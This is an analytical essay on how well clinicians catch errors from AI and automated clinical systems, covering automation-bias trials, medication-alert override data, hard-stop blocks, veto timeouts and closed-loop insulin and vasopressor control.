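*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

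Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If all of the loss came from the three cases with errors, scores in those cases fell by around 28 points. Using the recommendations was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted them. The comparison again combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Still, many physicians evidently followed the model despite knowing that it could be wrong.

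Citations are a common remedy because they let the reader check the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. After seeing the AI's answer, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

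The average hides a large effect of the citations:

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were good at resisting wrong advice when the sources looked irrelevant. When a source seemed to support the wrong advice, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small. The researchers also didn't assign citation support at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible, but those are the mistakes an approver needs to catch.

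The counts also give a rough estimate of *c*, the share of wrong proposals that the clinician catches in the earlier numerical illustration. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, or 34%. In the other cases, some physicians may have rejected the AI's answer but kept a different wrong one, which would still have blocked a bad order. Counting every such case as a catch gives an upper limit of 82%. In the illustration, when the system was right 20% of the time, approval was better than having no system only if clinicians caught about half of its mistakes. The range from 34% to 82% includes that threshold, so approval could be better or worse than having no system.

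Figures from other experiments look far more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI help for reading lung tissue in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI output with harmful results in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%.

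These percentages count all cases, not just the ones where the AI was wrong, so they don't estimate *c*. If a system is wrong once in 500 cases and its users accept everything, the harm rate is also 0.2%. A low figure may reflect an accurate system, careful users or both, and a hospital needs to know which. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, advice that contradicted an expert's first estimate corrected only 29 mistakes while causing the 38.

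Most of this evidence comes from written cases or stored images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that few randomized studies have tested live support during consultations. With real patients, clinicians may check more carefully because someone is at risk, or less carefully because others are waiting.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

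A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent view. One possible remedy is to have the reviewer decide first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's output along with the image. The other recorded a provisional answer before seeing the output and could then revise it.

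Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their minds. They took no longer, which surprised the researchers. Showing the output first improved results overall because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but only slightly, because they also adopted its errors. The order made little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life.

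Deciding first therefore seems to make people more independent but no better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. In the earlier illustration, it probably raises *c*, but it also raises *r*, the share of right proposals that the clinician rejects. That tradeoff is good for a new system of unknown accuracy but poor for one that is right 98% of the time.

Having physicians answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't fully protect against its errors either. The dermatology physicians all answered first, and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them with a wrong one. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI help improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or a second opinion.

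On the ward, the nurse could record the patient's sleepiness and breathing before seeing the proposed dose. This takes perhaps a minute and provides a bedside observation that the software lacks. That observation may be more useful than the independent opinion.

### Losing the skill to check

An approver has to be able to do the task well enough to recognize a bad answer, and long use of AI may erode that ability. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopy to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward.

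That relative drop of about a fifth is worrying, but the study compared two periods without a control group, so the patients may have differed or the doctors may have become busier. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from a single study, not an established effect. AI also helps while it is running. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

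Even a modest loss of skill would matter for approvals. A hospital might measure *c* in the first month, find that clinicians catch 80% of mistakes, and still rely on that figure three years later, when they catch far fewer. Switching a faulty system back to reporting also works only if the staff can still manage without it. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends that doctors set aside time to practise without AI, which would slow the loss of skill and let the hospital measure it.

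### The case that approval is no failsafe

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* analysis, that hospitals can't rely on a clinician's review to protect patients from AI errors. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review, but argue that it rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians can reliably detect and correct the errors of complex systems while looking after patients.

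In the paper's main example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the tool's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool was right, the delay has harmed the patient and the doctor may be liable. The doctor is formally free to refuse, but refusing takes more time and carries more personal risk, so the design encourages agreement.

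The clinicians who are supposed to catch the errors already have little time or attention to spare. They often can't see how the software reached its answer, and they have to fit that answer to each patient's medical, cultural and moral circumstances. Many of the tools have also had little outside scrutiny. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say that risk scores in emergency departments are often locally developed and unregulated, and that generative AI in primary care is often unregulated too. For such tools, the clinician may be the only safeguard. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

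In *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight to cursory approval. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Price expects careful oversight to be hardest in poorly funded settings, where care is most rushed. Lawton and colleagues worry that a doctor who mainly sense-checks a machine is no longer doing what doctors do best, such as responding to a patient's preferences.

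Another objection is that the reviewer may make a good system worse. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) makes the same point about complex reasoning tasks, but accepts that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. The lung cancer software of Wang and colleagues also scored about 19 points higher alone than physicians using it. These results all come from written cases, where the software has every relevant fact and there is no patient to look at.

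The experiments support Toro-Tobon and colleagues' central claim. Clinicians miss a substantial share of an AI's mistakes, and training, explanations and citations haven't fixed this. But a check that catches some mistakes can still be worth having. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong. If clinicians catch 65% of those, about 18 wrong actions reach patients instead of 50. That may be a large benefit, but it isn't a failsafe. A hospital that finds 18 wrong actions unacceptable needs to make the system more accurate before it tries to make clinicians more attentive.

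### Fewer and better-checked approvals

If attention is limited, hospitals can ask for approval less often. A nurse who gets 40 requests in a night and takes three minutes over each spends two hours of the shift on them. If only the ten requests for new drugs or higher doses needed approval, the nurse could spend six minutes on each and still save an hour. The other 30 would have to become either plain alerts or automatic actions. A hospital could also review every case at first and fewer later, as in Utah's programme for automated drug renewals.

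If clinicians review only the proposals that the software rates as uncertain, they won't see the mistakes it rates as confident. The dermatology study suggests that clinicians are also worst at catching the mistakes that look best supported. Selecting proposals by the harm a wrong action could do is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the software's confidence ratings being accurate.

Another approach is to direct the reviewer's attention with a second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher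 than the rest (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a useful gain, and it took almost none of the physicians' time. But in a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, there are unusually many mistakes for a warning light to flag. The light also helps only when the other models don't share the first one's error, and a green light could discourage checking, as at Penda.

Hospitals can also test their reviewers with seeded errors, which are wrong proposals inserted on purpose. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a harmless bag. If an AI is rarely wrong, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors that occur, according to a brief from AHRQ, the US agency behind PSNet. Seeded errors might help by giving clinicians more to find, and they let the hospital measure *c* directly instead of guessing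 it.

For these tests to be safe, the ordering software must block a seeded order even if the clinician approves it, and should tell the clinician at once that it was a test. The seeded errors also have to resemble the system's actual mistakes. If the hospital seeds doses that are 100 times too high, nearly everyone will catch them and the estimate of *c* will be too high. If clinicians catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, and running 50 tests at two a week takes almost half a year. The tests also take clinicians' attention away from patients, and the argument for using them in clinical approvals seems to rest more on this reasoning than on trials.

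Review time is much easier to measure, since the record already shows when the nurse opened the request and when they answered it. If the nurse answered in four seconds, they cannot have read an hour of breathing data, two doses and a list of gaps. But a long review time is weak evidence of careful reading, because the nurse may have opened the request and then gone to help another patient. Extra time also may not prevent mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made the errors that followed wrong advice larger but not more frequent.

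Managers could misuse data on approval times by pressing slow reviewers to hurry, so they would do better to look at the ward as a whole. If most approvals on a ward take a few seconds and staff refuse almost nothing, the hospital should either send staff fewer requests or hold the system to the standard it would apply to one that acts without approval.

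## Overrides, vetoes and automatic blocks

The term "override" covers actions that require very different things of the clinician. A nurse who refuses a proposed change to an infusion leaves the patient's care as it was. If the software has already changed the rate, the nurse has to stop it and work out what the rate should be. If the software blocks an order, the doctor has to find a way past the block while the patient waits.

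### Rejecting advice, stopping an action and passing a block

To reject advice, a clinician has to know the patient well enough to see why the advice is wrong. They need no special authority, because the decision was already theirs. They can usually take as long as the patient's condition allows.

Stopping an action under way is more urgent, because the harm can grow while it continues, but it takes less knowledge. A nurse who sees a pump speeding up for no obvious reason should stop it before finding out why. Hospitals should therefore give this power to almost anyone at the bedside, including staff who couldn't have ordered the treatment. These people can only use it if they can tell that the software has acted.

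Overriding a block takes the most knowledge. The doctor has to understand what the block protects against and why this patient is an exception, and needs the authority to prescribe the drug. The time available varies a lot. A patient in cardiac arrest can't wait for a phone call, but a patient starting a long-term drug can often wait until the next day.

Someone who has one of these powers may not have the others. For example, a nurse may be allowed to dismiss every dosing suggestion but have no quick way to stop a pump that the software is already adjusting.

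### What the system does after someone stops it

A stop button needs a fallback state, the condition the system enters when someone presses the button. Suppose software has lowered a morphine infusion from 2 mg an hour to 1 mg, and a nurse presses stop. The pump could stay at 1 mg, return to 2 mg or switch off. Staying at 1 mg or switching off is safer until someone has assessed the patient, because the higher rate may have been slowing the patient's breathing.

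Stopping the infusion could be the most dangerous choice for a drug that maintains blood pressure. Holding the current rate is also wrong if the software has just set a bad one. The best default is probably the last rate a clinician ordered, but a rate from six hours ago may no longer suit the patient, so an alarm should also call someone to the bedside.

Actions with several steps are harder to stop safely. Suppose software is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another, and someone stops it after it has cancelled the first drug but before it has ordered the second. The patient then has no protection against clots. If the software orders the new drug first, a stop in the middle could leave the patient on both. The software should treat the switch as a single step, or at least show which orders are active.

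When someone stops the software from controlling a treatment, the software's alarms should stay on. The display should also name the person who now controls the dose, since colleagues may assume the software still does.

### How often clinicians override medication alerts

Most of the evidence on overrides concerns warnings about drug orders. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025, preprint) pooled studies of drug interaction warnings. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings, and the rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

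*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians overrode 95% of them. For inpatients, the software raised more than three alerts for every drug ordered. Clinicians recorded no reason for 37.7% of the overrides.

Whether an override is appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert and the care setting. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which reviewers judged 63–100% of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts, but 0–95% for drug interaction alerts. For alerts about kidney function, the figure was 87.5% in a study of intensive-care units and 12% in a study of outpatients. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the intensive-care study concerned electrolytes such as potassium,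 and the researchers considered those alerts clinically insignificant.

Inappropriate overrides seem to be dangerous. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that looked for harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides. The intensive-care study found 16.5 drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. But the researchers classed nearly all of these injuries as only possibly caused by the drug, and most were abnormal measurements on a heart tracing.

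### Poor alerts, careless clinicians or both

A high override rate can mean that the alerts are bad, that clinicians ignore good ones, or both. Suppose clinicians at each of three hospitals override 90 of 100 alerts.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts that clinicians followed | 10 of 10 | 5 of 50 | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong alerts that clinicians followed | 0 of 90 | 5 of 50 | 9 of 90 |
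| Override rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Appropriate overrides | 100% | 50% | 90% |

Hospital A has very poor alerts and excellent clinicians. Hospital B has much better alerts, but its clinicians follow only one in ten, whether the alerts are right or wrong, so they probably aren't reading them. Hospital C has both problems. Its clinicians fail to follow nine of every ten correct alerts, yet 90% of their overrides are appropriate because nearly all of the alerts are wrong. Anyone who reviewed only the overrides could easily mistake Hospital C for a success, so hospitals also need to know what share of correct alerts their clinicians follow.

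Reviewers can assess this by judging the alert and the response separately. HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a news summary of a journal article, describes a framework that distinguishes successes, justifiable overrides, clinicians' failures to follow good alerts, and unintended harm. When reviewers applied it to 487 alerts about patients with acute kidney injury, they agreed on whether the alert was appropriate in 85% of cases. They disagreed in the other 15%, so whether an alert is appropriate isn't always clear, even to someone with time to study the chart.

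Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, suggest comparing override rates across types of alert to help explain why clinicians override them. If clinicians override every type at a similarly high rate, they may have become numb to alerts in general. If they inappropriately override one type much more often than the rest, they may be misjudging that risk, or the alert's explanation of it may be poor. Cutting the number of alerts could help in the first case but could remove needed warnings in the second. Ray and colleagues would diagnose alert fatigue only if appropriate responses fell below an earlier baseline and stayed there, which a single override rate can't show.

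*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a case where clinicians do seem to be at fault. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts, and reviewers judged only 85 of the 289 overrides they checked to be appropriate. The 40 prescribers who triggered more than 20 alerts each overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the others. That fits alert fatigue, but these prescribers may also have more patients whose kidney disease they have already taken into account. The most frequent overriders' decisions were only slightly less appropriate than those of other prescribers, so retraining a few doctors wouldn't have solved the problem.

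A change in the rules sometimes alters the rate even when the doctors haven't changed. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied software that checks outpatient prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In April 2024, the hospital's pharmacists revised the dosing rule for a children's nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, but in May it flagged 3,022. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the hospital didn't issue rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, and it seems this was mostly because doctors agreed with the new alerts. By December the share had fallen to 33%.

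### The trial of a near-hard stop

An obvious response to clinicians clicking past warnings is to block the order. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomized trial, published in 2010, of a block on prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. This combination was a favourable case for a block. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed, and Penn Medicine quotes Strom's view that this is one of the very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter.

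HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes how the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident doctors, to the block or to usual practice at two hospitals. In usual practice, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination. When a clinician ordered both drugs at once, or ordered one for a patient already on the other, the block displayed a message that the system couldn't process the order. It was a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia (a lung infection in people with weak immunity) as the reason for the antibiotic.

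The block changed prescribing a great deal. The researchers analysed 342 alerts and counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded as desired to 57.2% of the alerts in the block group and 13.5% in the other group. In the other 83 of 194 cases in the block group, clinicians still reordered the drug, usually warfarin.

Four patients in the block group then had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought clinicians probably got distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist. In an editorial, David Bates was especially concerned about the antibiotic, which is the best drug for some serious infections. He judged that going without it was riskier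 for these patients than taking the combination would have been.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months, and the hospitals abandoned the block (AHRQ PSNet, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, 2016). The same board had at first rejected the trial because it considered the block so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

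The four delays came from 194 alerts (about 2%), and Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients was harmed. The trial's main measure was reordering rather than bleeding, so its results don't show whether the block did more harm than good. They do show a serious flaw in the measure, which counted it as a desired response when a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed.

### A block is an automated action

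Unlike even a very strong alert, a hard stop directly changes the patient's care. When the Penn software blocked an order for warfarin, the patient went without the drug, and no one had approved that decision for that patient. In effect, the software acted first and informed the clinician afterwards, leaving the clinician to reverse the block.

A hospital should therefore require the same evidence for a block as for software that cancels drugs by itself. It should know how often the block is wrong, how much harm a missed dose could do, and who would notice. About 300 patients a year at the Penn hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reasons, such as an infection risk in patients with HIV. Strom would reserve hard stops for cases with no acceptable alternative, such as preventing a pregnant woman from getting isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects.

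Omissions are also easy to overlook. A nurse or pharmacist can question a wrong dose because they can see the order, but when a system blocks an antibiotic, they have no order to check. A safer design would keep the unfinished order on the doctor's task list and alert a pharmacist if it was still there an hour later.

### When silence counts as consent

The Shanghai hospital uses a form of veto for some prescriptions. If the software raises a warning and the doctor disagrees, the doctor has to write a reason, and a pharmacist reviews it if one is online. If the pharmacist approves, or doesn't reply within 30 seconds, the hospital issues the prescription.

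In 2024, 1,384 prescriptions went to a pharmacist, and 295 of them (21%) timed out without an answer. The hospital issued 221 of those. Pharmacists objected to about one in five of the prescriptions they did answer. If they would have objected to the unanswered ones at the same rate, the hospital issued about 45 prescriptions that a pharmacist would have challenged. A doctor had chosen each of these drugs, but when software proposes an action and nobody responds, the action can go ahead without anyone having decided on it.

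On a busy ward, a veto can amount to approval by default. In the opioid infusion example, suppose the pump pauses after a 30-second countdown. With invented numbers, suppose also that a nurse sees one announcement in five before the time runs out, and would cancel 80% of the mistaken pauses they see. The nurse would then cancel 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all mistaken pauses. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 98 of the 114 alerts were false, so the nurse would cancel about 16 of those 98 pauses and the other 82 would go ahead. The nurse would cancel even fewer on nights when several patients need help at once.

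This can still be defensible for a pause, because the 82 patients lose some pain relief for a few minutes, while nearly all of the 16 patients in danger stop receiving opioid within half a minute. The pause has to be brief, so the alarm must keep sounding until someone comes, and the hospital should check how long staff take to arrive.

It isn't defensible if the same software starts a drug, because 82 patients would then receive an irreversible dose of a drug they didn't need. Even naloxone can suddenly return a patient to severe pain after surgery. A nurse's silence also isn't evidence that the patient needs treatment, unlike the silence of a patient in a defibrillator vest.

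Lengthening the veto window from 30 seconds to 30 minutes would let the nurse see more of the announcements. But a patient who can safely wait 30 minutes for a veto can usually wait 30 minutes for an approval, and if approval is required, the drug won't start just because the nurse missed the request. If nobody answers, the software should pass the request to another clinician, as in the earlier morphine example.

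The record should also show "no response" instead of "approved" when a window expires. The unanswered reviews in Shanghai can be counted only because the software logged them separately.

### When overriding is too easy

The main objection to these powers is that easy overrides defeat the protection. If a clinician can pass any safeguard with one click, it may help only those who were already careful. The Shanghai hospital withheld 1% of the prescriptions that triggered a simple reminder, 54% of those that triggered a warning, and 97% of those that triggered a mandatory alert, which required the doctor to revise the prescription. The comparison is rough because the three levels covered different problems, but the randomized trial at Penn also found that making overrides harder changed what clinicians did.

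A hospital can require clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert. This makes them pause and gives the hospital something to review, but clinicians may come to enter a reason just to get past the alert. The hospital in Shanghai withheld only 3% of the flagged prescriptions for which doctors had written a reason, compared with 41% of the rest. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since doctors who write a reason have usually decided to go ahead. The most common reason in the reviews by both O'Sullivan and colleagues and Poly and colleagues is "will monitor", which doesn't commit the clinician to any monitoring. A hospital could make follow-up more likely by having the software draft an order for the relevant blood test or heart tracing whenever a clinician selects that reason.

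A health system can also require a second clinician to approve an override. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) describes a Saudi health system that did this after a patient came to harm. If the record shows a severe reaction to the same drug, another prescriber has to co-sign the order. The software then also orders a kit for treating anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. The designers limited the rule to exact drug matches because warnings about related drugs are often irrelevant.

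The incident that led to this rule gives some reason to doubt that adding a second prescriber will help, because the prescriber, the pharmacist and the nurse had all bypassed the allergy alert. A second prescriber may also be hard to find at night. Still, a co-signature may work better because the second prescriber gets a rare and specific question instead of one more pop-up. The team planned to monitor the results for two years, but the 2024 article doesn't report any.

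For emergencies, a hospital can provide a bypass that works at once and have someone review each use later. Automated dispensing cabinets, which store drugs on the ward, already have a bypass that lets a nurse take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* found that nurses often use it when nothing is urgent. The causes include queues at the cabinet and confusion about when the bypass is allowed.

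The review also describes a possible fix, which is to allow the bypass only for particular indications. A nurse could then get adrenaline immediately during a cardiac arrest but would have to wait for a pharmacist to check a routine antibiotic. Reviewing bypasses afterward can't protect a patient who received the wrong drug, but it can show why bypasses keep happening. If most of them happened because doctors entered prescriptions late, the hospital needs to get prescriptions written sooner, and a stricter lock on the cabinet would only make patients wait longer.

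## Automated treatments that do not wait for approval

Some treatments need so many small decisions that nobody could approve each one. Automated insulin pumps adjust their dose every 5 to 10 minutes, according to *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these systems. That is 144 to 288 decisions a day. If the wearer took 30 seconds to approve each one, they would spend 72 to 144 minutes a day doing so, and about a third of the requests would arrive while they were asleep.

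For other treatments, a person could approve each action, but the delay would do harm. Noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, starts to work within a minute or two and wears off almost as fast. After major surgery, a nurse may have to adjust it every few minutes, and if the nurse is with another patient, the blood pressure stays wrong until the nurse returns. In the earlier illustration, *d*, the share of the benefit lost to delay, would be large here. If *d* reaches 100%, requiring approval can only do harm, because the right actions come too late to help and some of the wrong ones are still approved.

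This argument against requiring approval is stronger than the one about inattentive reviewers, because no amount of care, training or better screen design lets a nurse be at two beds at once.

### One cycle of a closed loop

Suppose a patient has low blood pressure after heart surgery. A clinician sets a target of 70 mm Hg for the average pressure in the arteries, and software controls a noradrenaline pump that is running at 4.0 mL an hour. With invented numbers, the loop works like this:

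1. The sensor, a thin tube in an artery, reads 62.
2. The software checks whether the reading is believable. If the pressure had dropped to zero in a second, someone had probably closed a tap on the line, and the software should hold the dose and sound an alarm.
3. The controller subtracts the reading from the target and gets an error of 8. Its rule adds 0.1 mL an hour for each mm Hg, so it requests 0.8 more.
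4. The limits allow a rise of at most 0.5 per cycle and a total of 10, so the software cuts the request to 0.5.
5. The actuator, which is the pump, moves to 4.5 and confirms the change.
6. A minute later the sensor reads 66. The error is now 4, and the controller adds 0.4.
7. An alarm calls the nurse if the pressure stays below 60 for two minutes or the dose reaches its limit.
8. If the sensor signal disappears, the loop enters its fallback state. The pump holds a steady rate while the alarm calls someone to take over.

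The rule in this example depends only on the accumulated error, because each change adds to the rate already running. Many real controllers combine three terms:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here *u* is the dose rate and *e* is the error. The first term responds to the current size of the error, the second to how long it has lasted, and the third to how fast it is changing. The constants set the strength of each response. If they are too high, the controller keeps raising the dose before the last change has taken effect, and the pressure swings above and below the target. Other controllers use a model of the body to forecast the effects of several possible doses, then choose one.

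Avital and colleagues point out that a wrong calculation matters less when the controller will soon take a new measurement and recalculate. The Burn Navigator, which advises on fluids for burn patients, relies on hourly urine output, so it has to forecast the next hour to avoid lagging behind changes in the patient's condition.

### From approving doses to setting targets

The clinician no longer chooses each dose but still has to decide whether 70 is the right blood pressure target. A patient who has had high blood pressure for years may need a higher one. Clinicians set targets less often than they would adjust doses, so they can give each target more thought, but a bad one affects every dose until someone changes it.

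Clinicians also have to watch for problems that the closed loop hides. If the patient starts to bleed internally, the controller gives more noradrenaline and the displayed pressure stays at about 70. Under manual control, a nurse would have seen the pressure fall, but here the warning sign is the rising dose, so the alarm needs to track the dose as well as the pressure.

A loop can't easily detect a small error in its own sensor either. If someone leaves the pressure sensor 10 cm above the level of the heart, it reads about 7 mm Hg too low. The controller raises the true pressure to about 7 mm Hg above the target, while the display shows it on target. Avital and colleagues report that the concerns about closed loops raised at a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) workshop included unreliable sensors, complacency, fading skills and loss of awareness of the patient's situation.

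### How insulin pumps gained authority

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much can make a person unconscious within hours. The first insulin pumps linked to continuous glucose sensors showed the readings, and the person made every decision.

Manufacturers then let the pump withhold insulin. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes Medtronic's Paradigm Veo, which stops insulin for up to two hours if glucose is low and the person doesn't acknowledge the alarm. The pump acts unless the person vetoes it because, as with a wearable defibrillator, a lack of response suggests the person needs help. Glucose that stays low for two to four hours can cause seizures, whereas studies of pauses in insulin delivery had found only mild rises in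 glucose afterwards.

Later pumps acted on glucose forecasts. *Ramadan fasting and type 1 diabetes*, a case report, describes one of them, Tandem's Basal-IQ, which stops insulin when it predicts that glucose will fall below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes and restarts it when the trend reverses. It can't withhold insulin for more than two hours in any two-and-a-half-hour period.

The evidence for this limited form of automation is fairly good. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies of pumps that automatically suspend insulin delivery, 10 of them randomized, with 1,130 participants in total. Device makers funded five of the studies and gave equipment or other support to three more. For the Medtronic pump, *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reports a reduction in low glucose and a slight increase in high glucose.

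Giving extra insulin is riskier, because nobody can take back a mistaken dose. Researchers tested automated dosing at night before relying on it all day. Thabit, Elleri and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, pooled home studies of 40 people who used a closed loop only overnight. Night is a sensible time to start, since people rarely eat or exercise then and can't easily adjust the dose themselves.

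Most current systems are "hybrid" closed loops, which adjust insulin all day but need the user to announce meals. The table follows the stages that Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) describe from the user's point of view in *Fully closed-loop systems*.

| Stage | What the pump does alone | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Readings only | Delivers insulin as programmed | Makes every change |
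| Suspend when low or on prediction | Withholds insulin for a time | Handles high glucose, meals and exercise |
| Hybrid closed loop | Raises and lowers insulin | Announces meals and exercise |
| No meal announcement | Also covers meals | Handles exercise and changes in insulin needs |

In every row, the person also deals with failed equipment.

Some people with diabetes and their relatives didn't follow the manufacturers' sequence of stages. Under the slogan "#WeAreNotWaiting", they built closed-loop systems from existing pumps and published the code years before anyone could buy such a system. They considered the delay harmful. But they were taking the risk for themselves or their children and could watch the results all day, so their example gives limited support to a hospital that wants to skip stages with its patients.

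### What the insulin trials measured

Trials usually report time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a six-month randomized trial of Control-IQ, a hybrid system, in 168 people aged 14 or over. With the closed loop, time in range rose from 61% to 71%, an increase of about 2.4 hours a day. It stayed at 59% among participants who had a pump and a sensor but adjusted insulin themselves.

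Closed-loop insulin delivery also helps people whose diabetes is already well controlled. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, 29 such adults tried both treatments in random order and spent 76.2% of the time in range with the closed loop, compared with 65.6% with their usual pump. The gain doesn't come from allowing more low glucose. A meta-analysis, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, found that Control-IQ reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 0.42 percentage points, or about six minutes a day.

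Fully automatic insulin systems have done well in hospital, where nobody has to announce meals for a patient fed through a tube. *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support* compared 21 patients on a closed loop with 22 on usual insulin. Glucose was within a narrower target range 68.4% of the time with the closed loop and 36.4% with usual insulin, and low glucose was similarly rare in both groups. The difference is large, but the trial was small and the staff knew which patients had the loop.

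*Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* reports a crossover trial of 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis. They spent 52.8% of the time in the target glucose range with closed-loop control and 37.7% with standard insulin therapy. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* adds that one participant had a severe episode of low glucose during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm wasn't running. One case can't show how common this is, but it's a reason to test the fallback for when the algorithm stops as carefully as the algorithm itself.

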